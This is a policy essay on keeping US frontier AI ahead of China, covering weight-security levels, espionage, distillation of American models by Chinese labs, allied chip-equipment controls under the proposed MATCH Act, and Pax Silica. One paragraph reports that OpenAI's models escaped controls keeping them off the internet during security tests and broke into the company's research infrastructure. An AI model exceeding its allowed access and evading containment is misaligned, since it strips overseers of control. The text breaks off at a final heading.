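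| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate, industrial spies or a disloyal employee | For outsiders, ten professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million and help from their government |
| 5 | The strongest states on one of their top priorities | 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

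The most capable states can run more than 100 level-4 operations a year, but only a handful of the largest kind. Level-4 security might therefore be enough until a government makes a particular model one of its top priorities. RAND is also less confident about level 5. It says a level-4 system can "likely" stop most routine state operations, but that a level-5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones.

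AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what a level-5 attack might look like. Hackers might probe the network while intelligence officers recruit employees and other specialists tamper with hardware before delivery or study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues. To resist such an attack, a laboratory would need something like the sealed, guarded facilities the US government uses for highly classified work. Its computers would have no outside connection, and it would have to check where every component came from.

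A commercial model, however, has to be connected to its customers. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, told AI Frontiers that nobody had a reliable way to put an AI system on the internet without risking that attackers would extract the weights. Banks can trust encryption because cryptographers have tried to break it for decades, but AI systems have no such record. Level 5 therefore requires new research as well as physical security.

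RAND thinks most frontier developers may already do much of what the first two levels require and could probably start on the third now, though it does not grade individual companies. The top two levels may need government help. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard, roughly corresponding to level 3, that was meant to stop criminal hackers but not state hackers who specifically targeted the company.

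The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 suggests that even basic barriers inside a leading laboratory can fail. According to *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen 2026), OpenAI's models first got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during security tests, and they also broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure. The incident did not directly test OpenAI's defences against outsiders, because the models started inside its systems, but a spy who had recruited an employee would also start inside.

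### Ideas that fit in a sentence

RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. Some are large, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but tiny ones can be just as valuable. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that an overheard phone call could have revealed it.

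A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes. Even at level 2, a company keeps them only on servers, so its security staff know where they are and who can reach them. A research idea is harder to guard because it may exist at once in code, design documents, chat messages, presentations and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal research ideas. Most also apply to model weights, but six are new, including approaching former employees, getting people to reveal more than they intended in casual conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted worried most about people. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some common failures, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

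The main defence is to limit how many people know all the secrets. At level 2 this means telling only the teams that need to know. Level 3 adds formal groups with membership lists, and level 4 separates their data by encryption, so a planted employee could reach only one group's work. At level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, so this last rule also prevents some useful work.

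Some ideas get out because outsiders can see them in the product. Once one company sold a model that reasoned at length before answering, its competitors knew the approach worked and could look for their own way to do it. RAND says some ideas give an advantage for only weeks before competitors find them, while others give one for years. Secrecy helps most when an idea leaves no visible trace in the model's behaviour and few other people are close to discovering it.

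A developer can protect different assets at different levels, for example its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. This is much cheaper than protecting everything at level 4, and it makes sense if the main worry is a hostile state running a dangerous model. Aschenbrenner wanted the ideas protected first because he worried more about the model a rival would build next than about the theft of a current one.

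### What secrecy costs the leader

According to RAND, researchers start to notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works. At level 4, staff report their personal relationships, work remotely only from approved places, and submit their publications and foreign travel for review. At level 5, some might live on site. RAND does not estimate how much these restrictions would slow research, so Aschenbrenner's figure of 10% remains a guess.

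The experts RAND consulted agreed that these measures were costly and that they were needed against top attackers, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the cost. People from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproofed and shielded rooms, which most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered essential.

Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory does not require direct access to the full model's weights, so only small groups would work under the strictest security rules. Restricting access does less to protect research ideas, since researchers need to know the methods they are trying to improve.

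Vetting may be the security measure with the biggest drawbacks. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top AI researchers come from China originally. Background checks can take years, and many of these researchers might not pass. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. If a clearance system turned these researchers away, some could join Chinese laboratories and take what they know with them.

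Secrecy between American companies also slows their own progress. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. If Google had kept it secret, China would have learned of it later, but so would OpenAI. It is hard to say how many such ideas American companies are now hiding from one another, or how much faster each would move if it knew the others' ideas.

### Known thefts and intrusions

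The best-documented theft of AI secrets in these years involved files about hardware. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential documents about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had read employees' discussions on an internal OpenAI forum in 2023, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

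Other thieves have stolen access to models. Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models in December 2024, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone with a stolen key does not have a copy of the model and can use it only until the owner cancels the key.

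In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked the weights of an older model online, according to the French company. Mistral had already given that model to customers, so the leak is weak evidence of how well companies protect models they never hand over.

None of these cases involved a state copying a frontier model's weights. That is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because an intelligence service that succeeded would keep quiet, and the victim might never notice.

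### Training on a model's answers

Distillation, which uses a stronger model to train a weaker one, requires no break-in. A developer can collect the stronger model's answers, or have it write out its reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, clean up existing training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at a problem. Companies routinely distill their own models to produce smaller ones. They also distill each other's, as Elon Musk acknowledged in court about his company xAI and OpenAI's models.

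Anthropic does not allow use of its models from China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of gaining access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, and promised to help American companies defend themselves. A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish offenders. 何 reported that critics of the bill think it relies too much on breaches of a company's terms of service, which are private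 contracts that the company can rewrite whenever it likes. The critics also wanted stronger evidence before the government publicly listed anyone as an offender.

Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging it to do so. A second, milder bill, introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on preventing one (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

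In July, Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a senior official had accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation. The agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. That month Anthropic also reported new campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's alone had produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July, nine times the total Anthropic had disclosed in February.

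Beijing rejected the accusations and warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University quoted by CNAS, was more candid, saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

The agencies' account also contains a mistake, or at least a confusing simplification. It says DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release that January, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later models or updates. The discrepancy is a reason not to treat every detail as established, though it does not refute the accusation.

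### How much distillation helps

CNAS makes the fullest public case that distillation matters a great deal. It argues mainly that Chinese AI companies are competent, compete fiercely with one another, and would not put so much effort into distillation if it did not work. It adds that China has few companies selling the expert-written training data that American laboratories buy, so Chinese developers may depend on American models for it. Epoch AI has found that distillation improved some publicly available models on particular benchmarks.

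The first argument shows that distillation is worth the money, but it costs far less than building a data centre, so a company would sensibly do it even if it brought the next model forward by only a few weeks.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, was more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Lambert estimated that the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. That is enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But Lambert did not consider the data crucial to Chinese models, or expect anyone to be able to measure its effect in months.

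CNAS uses Lambert's token estimate to reach a stronger conclusion. It compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and says that even a third of the total would be "orders of magnitude" larger. A third would be 50 to 130 billion tokens, or 8 to 20 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The laboratories also had unequal shares of the exchanges. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek got about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset, though the comparison does hold for MiniMax.

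Lambert's main technical objection is that copied answers cannot replace a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and learns from the solutions that turn out to be right. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, likewise says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. The developer also doubts that Chinese laboratories depend on American models for data, since China has plenty of experts who could write it, though using a model is cheaper and easier.

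CNAS argues that distillation gives a Chinese laboratory's model a better starting point, so the model solves more of the practice problems and learns more from them. CNAS adds that an American model can judge whether an attempt succeeded when no simple check exists. The laboratory still needs its own chips to run the attempts, so distillation reduces the harm from a chip shortage but does not end the shortage.

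In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the three laboratories but some of China's strongest models. This is at best weak evidence that distillation contributes little, because DeepSeek may have distilled other companies' models, and Chinese laboratories can learn from each other's open ones. Sokhansanj wanted the government to measure how much distillation contributes before imposing heavy restrictions. He also rejected the word "theft", since a distiller never gets the weights or the code, and thought the law should target fake accounts and not the use of a model's answers.

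The evidence has changed somewhat since Lambert and Sokhansanj wrote. In July, Sokhansanj said there was no evidence that distillers had obtained a model's full private reasoning. In September, Anthropic said that Alibaba had collected written-out reasoning from Claude on a large scale and used it to train three versions of Qwen. Anthropic also said its own experiments showed "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and logical reasoning, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had harvested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, and a gain on particular tasks does not directly show how many months a rival has gained.

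The effect is hard to isolate in the case of Kimi K3. Because Fable 5 was suspended in June, the public had been able to use it for only about three and a half weeks when the White House accused Moonshot on 22 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine K3 late in training, but building a model of that size takes much longer, so Fable could not have supplied most of K3's ability. Earlier American models may have supplied more.

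CNAS accepts that nobody can directly measure the effect of distillation. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need data that only the Chinese companies have.

Comparing compute with model quality gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation helps China. China's sevenfold disadvantage in compute should put its models about ten months behind American ones, but they were four to eight months behind in mid-2026. If distillation explained the whole difference, it would shorten China's lag by two to six months. More efficient methods probably explain part of the difference, so distillation probably contributes less. This calculation is crude, and the limit would be too low if Chinese methods were otherwise much worse than American ones.

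The April memorandum said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A distilled model can in principle outperform the model it was trained to imitate. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of its largest model, Opus, partly because of distillation within the company.

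### Whether companies can stop it

Lambert thinks that distillation is almost impossible to prevent completely while companies sell access to their models, and that limiting chip sales would do far more. CNAS is more hopeful. It notes that the developer and each cloud company see only part of a distillation campaign, and that antitrust and privacy law make them hesitant to share information. CNAS wants the government to confirm that these companies may share warnings, and to sanction the intermediaries first and the Chinese developers later if they continue.

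The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. If a company suspects the wrong customer, that customer will get worse answers than they paid for without knowing it. Hiding a model's reasoning can also hurt legitimate users. According to Lambert, Google stopped showing users how its Gemini models reasoned, probably for fear of distillation, although outside researchers had been building on that material.

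The surest way to protect a model is not to sell it. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations. But a company that withholds its best model loses most of the revenue from it, and allied governments have already reacted badly to losing access.

### How long a theft would help a country short of chips

Stolen weights are useful immediately, and the benefit lasts about as long as the thief would have needed to build an equally good model alone. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 estimated this time at 9 to 11 months from the model's April announcement. A thief who copied the weights that day would have gained most of a year, and would then have had to steal again to keep the advantage.

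A chip shortage would limit what the thief could do with the copy, but it would not prevent every dangerous use. Even if an American model needed ten times the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, a Chinese intelligence agency could find enough chips to run several copies for hacking. Serving hundreds of millions of users would take far more chips.

The same limit would apply if China stole a model that can do AI research by itself, the theft Aschenbrenner feared most. With a seventh of the chips, China could run roughly a seventh as many copies of the model as the United States could. The theft would erase the American lead on the day it happened, but the lead would then probably start to grow again.

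Stolen ideas help with every later model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use them. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots pleasant to use. A country that stole it before publication would have had no new model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

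The formula for the capability gap can also estimate the effect of stealing ideas. Suppose Chinese methods were a year behind, which would make Chinese compute about a third as productive. With a sevenfold shortage of chips as well, China would be about 15 months behind. If it stole every missing idea, it would still be about ten months behind because of the chips. It would also have to keep stealing, since American researchers would keep finding new methods. The measured gap is under ten months, so Chinese methods are probably less than a year behind, and there may be less left to steal than Aschenbrenner thought in 2024.

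Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, fears that China is staying behind on purpose. In an interview with Johnson, he described China copying American models for 5% to 10% of the cost, waiting for American investment to falter, and then spending the savings to overtake. To do that, China would need far more chips than it can now make or import, and money alone cannot produce them quickly. It would also need to find new methods once there was nobody ahead to copy. According to Epoch AI, many of the most notable advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, have come from the organisations with the most compute.

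## Whether allies adopt and keep matching controls

Chinese factories make few AI chips largely because they cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, many of which are not American. The three big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are strong in depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip, but none competes with the Dutch company ASML in lithography. Japan's Nikon and Canon do, but they are far behind, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the Americans in etching and deposition. If the Dutch and Japanese ignored an American ban, China could therefore still buy lithography machines, and American companies would lose some orders to Tokyo Electron.

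### Three sets of rules

The United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 after months of American pressure. The Dutch company ASML has never sent China its most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. China's SMIC makes its best chips with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Netherlands began to require export licences for the better DUV models in September 2023 and added two more models a year later. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and cover 23 kinds of equipment. They do not name China, but they make exports easier to about forty friendly countries, which do not include China.

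The United States, the Netherlands and Japan differ most in their rules on servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still service machines there, even ones their governments would no longer let them sell to those factories. Both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and swap parts.

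The gap between U.S. and allied controls may be narrower in practice than in the published rules. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes "discreet steps" by the Dutch and Japanese governments to limit sales to and servicing at advanced Chinese factories.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main toolmakers** | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | ASML | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon |
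| **New machines for China** | Restricted since October 2022; last big update December 2024 | No EUV; licences for better DUV models since 2023 | Licences for 23 kinds of equipment since July 2023 |
| **Servicing at advanced Chinese factories** | Banned | Largely allowed | Largely allowed |
| **Share of revenue from China** | Roughly a third at each company | 27% in 2025 | Roughly two fifths at Tokyo Electron |

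CSIS puts China's share of ASML's income at 27%. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts it at nearly a third for the same year, and a December report puts it at about a fifth. These figures probably cover different periods, and some may leave out income from servicing.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales would be at risk if Washington gets the controls it wants. That would be most of ASML's Chinese business, out of total revenue of about €33 billion in 2025. The estimate is an upper limit because ASML could probably keep supplying the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix own in China. For Japanese and American companies, China's share of sales shows only how exposed they are, not how much they would lose. The American companies have already lost their business with China's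 most advanced factories, and their remaining sales there are mostly equipment for older kinds of chip.

### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to make the allies' rules as strict as America's. The House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the equipment and the Chinese factories it covers.
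2. Diplomats ask each allied supplier country to ban sales of that equipment throughout China, and to stop its companies from supplying or servicing the listed factories at all.
3. By day 150, officials either certify that every supplier country has done this or name the ones that have not.
4. For each country they name, the United States applies its own ban to that country's equipment, or cuts off the American components that the equipment needs.

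The bill would let officials extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps, so the Netherlands and Japan would have eight months at most. Washington could lift its own ban once a country had matched it, but would have to restore the ban within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its rules.

The equipment list would include every DUV immersion machine, regardless of precision. These machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. The list would also include the tools that make vertical connections through stacked chips, which China needs for high-bandwidth memory.

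The list of factories is broader still. It would cover the plants of Chinese toolmakers and any Chinese plant that Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have ever owned, including those that make ordinary chips. American companies would therefore lose some sales that current rules allow. The bill exempts existing factories in China as long as foreign companies own and run them.

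If allies refuse to match the controls, the bill would apply an unusually broad version of the foreign direct product rule. It would cover foreign equipment that contains any controlled American content, or any chip that American software or tools presumably helped to make, which includes almost every modern machine. ASML could not easily remove American components from its products, because its light sources come from Cymer, its subsidiary in California. ChinaTalk says Washington could in theory fine a company that defied the ban, seize its assets and cut it off from American technology.

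ChinaTalk describes the bill as making export controls almost permanent, because no president could relax them alone. But the House version as introduced would expire after five years, and a president who disliked the law could enforce it half-heartedly until then.

### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the MATCH Act, and supporters are trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill on 3 December, but does not say whether the MATCH Act was among them.

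The bill may still miss this year's deadline. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and wanted Congress to amend it first. Gallego still expected enough support to keep restricting China's access to chip technology, and the controversy over Nvidia and smuggling has strengthened that support.

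The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill. He and Prime Minister Rob Jetten had promised to do everything in their power to stop it. They object partly on principle. In November the Dutch foreign ministry called American controls on Dutch exports "unacceptable between partners", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, later said that allies should agree export restrictions together.

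### What a ban on servicing would achieve

Some experts told ChinaTalk that China's foreign chipmaking machines would all stop working within a year if nobody from ASML or Tokyo Electron maintained them. ChinaTalk doubts this. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese and live in China, so the factories could hire them directly, probably at higher pay.

Parts are harder to replace than people. A lithography machine uses up its lasers, which come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The bill does not make clear whether these suppliers could keep shipping lasers for a machine that ASML may no longer service. Beijing RSLaser might provide a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many chipmaking tools.

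The effect would also differ from tool to tool. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already close to what advanced chips require, although they may be slower and China makes too few. In lithography, Chinese companies meet only about 1% of China's needs, according to CSIS. If ASML's machines failed, advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years, in ChinaTalk's view.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Beijing is pushing in that direction anyway, having told chip factories in December 2025 to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese companies. But a factory that knows it may soon lose maintenance for its foreign machines has more reason to put up with bad Chinese ones, just as Tencent had more reason to buy from Huawei once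 it could not buy freely from Nvidia.

Even a successful ban would do little to Chinese AI at first. Chinese-made chips accounted for about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies in spring 2026. By the rough formula for converting compute into months, losing half of those chips would put Chinese models about one month further behind, and losing all of them about two. The effect would grow as China relied more on its own factories. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 could be several times all the compute Chinese companies have now. Most of that output depends on machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron or good copies of them. Controls on tools therefore matter much more for the balance in 2030 than in 2027, provided the allies keep them that long.

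### Whether coercion would cost more than it gains

CSIS's main objection is political. The Netherlands and Japan tightened their controls quietly, partly so that Beijing would have less reason to retaliate. A public American ultimatum would remove that protection. It would also come from a government that has threatened a NATO ally, imposed tariffs on Europe and, in June, cut allied users off from Anthropic's models.

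An ally that acts on American controls can face Chinese retaliation over a policy that Washington then doesn't carry through, as happened to the Netherlands with Nexperia. The company makes simple chips in the Netherlands and elsewhere, and had a Chinese owner. In September 2025 Washington announced a rule that would have extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Partly under that pressure, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia. China retaliated against the company's exports, which disrupted car production, including at Honda plants in Mexico. Washington then postponed the rule.

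CSIS also doubts that Washington could run the negotiations. The Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the officials who negotiated earlier deals, and it has restricted staff travel to meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of 42 countries that agrees on common lists of sensitive exports.

Other parts of CSIS's argument are weaker. The Netherlands and Japan both controlled items outside the Wassenaar lists in 2023, though CSIS says they cannot. CSIS also warns that the bill would hurt CXMT and YMTC during a worldwide memory shortage, when prices had jumped about 90% in a single quarter. That would raise costs for anyone buying a phone or a server. But supporters of the bill partly intend the harm to CXMT, since it is the company most likely to supply Huawei with high-bandwidth memory.

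ChinaTalk takes the opposite view of the politics. American officials have negotiated with both governments for years, so a deadline would hardly surprise them. A ban would threaten the income of a few companies but not the security of their countries. ChinaTalk doubts that allies who put up with threats to annex Greenland would break with Washington over servicing contracts. It also thinks a law could make Chinese retaliation less likely, because the president could tell Xi that Congress had left him no choice. That seems optimistic, since Beijing might not care which branch of the American government was responsible, and it could retaliate against the Netherlands instead.

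Allies have refused to follow American controls before. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments ordered companies on their territory to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. ASML would find it harder to continue than the pipeline's builders did, because it needs a steady supply of American parts. The Dutch could still respond in other ways, such as refusing to share what they know about ASML's Chinese customers. Washington needs that kind of help to find out which factories make advanced chips, and cannot get it through the foreign direct product rule.

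Coercion would probably work on the companies, at least for a few years. It is much less certain to work on allied governments, and if they stopped helping, Washington would have to police every spare part itself.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica is the friendlier side of American policy, and it does not require governments to match anyone's controls. The full text of the December 2025 declaration accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The declaration uses soft verbs such as recognise, encourage, support and seek. The governments "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, which is much weaker than guaranteeing supply.

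The text comes closest to export controls in a sentence about the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" leaves each country to set its own policy. The text does not mention China, set deadlines or provide for anyone to check what members do.

Seven countries first signed the Pax Silica declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. In April 2026, Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026) of the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs noted that the Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important places in the chip supply chain, had not joined. Membership then grew quickly. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the State Department had announced ten new signatories in late June. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026),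 a timeline by the American think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

The EU's signature changes nothing for ASML, because member states still decide on their own export licences.

The wider group of 35 countries signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They supported regulation that favours innovation, planned to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and agreed to "explore opportunities" to export AI systems together. The statement has no provision on export controls and does not stop signatories from working with China.

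Kazakhstan, which Washington had welcomed partly for its minerals, joined Pax Silica in June and then also signed up to China's rival framework, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported on a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories that they could not belong to both sides. According to The Next Web, American officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change.

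The letter overstates what the signatories agreed to. Washington can still exclude a country, since none has a right to membership, but the threat is only as strong as the benefits of belonging. So far, members get access to joint investments and hope for better access to American technology. Bean, who supports the initiative, admits that it has produced few tangible results and says it will lose credibility without them.

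The San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed on 15 November, comes closer to the subject of export controls. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer, and defined it to include software, materials, components, production processes and know-how. They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial zones and technology security. The technology security group could eventually discuss matching controls. But the declaration creates no treaty obligations or trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It also doesn't include all three of the main toolmaking countries, because the Netherlands did not sign.

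The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped to attract private and sovereign investors. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish that Congress had provided any of it. The department separately offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bean thinks such a system could help customs officers track AI chips, which would make it one of the few Pax Silica projects with a direct use in enforcing export controls.

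| Measure | What it requires | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| American, Dutch and Japanese export rules | Companies must get licences for listed equipment | Yes, but each government can change its own rules |
| MATCH Act | American officials would have to extend US bans to allied equipment | Not yet law |
| Pax Silica Declaration | Cooperation on supply chains and investment | No |
| Statement signed by 35 countries | Support for innovation and joint projects | No |
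| San Francisco Declaration | Working groups and shared definitions | No |
| Pax Silica Fund | The State Department seeks $250 million | No |

### CoCom, the Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies have previously kept common export controls in place for decades. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to withhold military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. Japan joined in 1952. CoCom had 17 members when they dissolved it in 1994.

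Like Pax Silica, CoCom was not based on a treaty, but it demanded far more of its members. They met in Paris to agree on detailed lists of controlled goods, and any member could veto another's request to export a listed item as an exception. Each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

Members complied mainly because they feared the Soviet Union and relied on the United States for troops and, in the early years, money. The Battle Act of 1951 let Washington stop aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but presidents granted exceptions instead. Even so, allies resisted controls that hurt their trade. Britain led a successful campaign to shorten the embargo lists in 1954. In 1957 it abandoned the stricter rules for China, and most other members did the same.

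Historians disagree about how much CoCom achieved. In *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded that the embargo had done little to slow Soviet economic or military growth in its first two decades. The evidence that it had an effect is stronger for electronics. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes a 1985 CIA study which found that Soviet copies of American processors were consistently about five years behind. Miller blames much of the delay on the Soviet decision to copy, since copying existing chips kept the country behind. The Soviet Union also had no large consumer market to pay for better factories. CoCom made copying slower and more expensive, but it explains only part of the five-year gap.

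Restricted goods got through the controls despite the vetoes. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, with controllers from the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg. The machines could shape large propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. The exporters obtained their licences by describing the machines as simpler models.

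CoCom learned of the sale only because an employee of a trading company involved in it reported it in 1985. When the affair became public two years later, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had also supplied controllers for machines that companies in several other member countries had sold to the Soviet Union. The military damage is hard to measure, because Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter, and spies had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them.

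Lithography should be easier to control than milling machines were. Dozens of Western companies made machine tools, and a smuggled one could run for years without its maker's help. ASML is almost the only supplier of advanced lithography machines, knows where it installed each one, and has staff near many of them. A ban on servicing would be easier to enforce than most of CoCom's rules for the same reasons.

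Persuading allies to match US controls is politically harder now than it was during the Cold War. Few big Western companies needed Soviet customers the way ASML and Tokyo Electron need Chinese ones. Dutch and Japanese leaders worry about China, but the Dutch in particular do not fear it as they once feared the Soviet army. The United States also has nothing like Marshall aid to offer them. Members of CoCom, the Cold War export-control group, quarrelled most over trade with China in the 1950s, when Britain and Japan saw a market there and the United States did not.

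In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued that CoCom worked best when Washington followed the rules it wanted others to follow. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, and discipline weakened. The Dutch could object to a similar double standard today, since Washington wants ASML to give up Chinese customers after allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. So far the Netherlands and Japan have kept the controls they introduced in 2023, and the Dutch have added to theirs. Neither country has agreed to stop its companies from servicing chipmaking equipment in China, which would cost them much more than the existing controls.

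## Whether security measures and alliances help or hinder each other

A ban on servicing chipmaking machines in China would cost the Netherlands and Japan a lot. How much it would slow China depends partly on China's alternatives. A Chinese company that can rent chips in Malaysia, or train its model on an American model's answers, may not need SMIC's chips for now. Supporters of a combined strategy therefore want to close all these routes at the same time.

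### Why closing one route may not be enough

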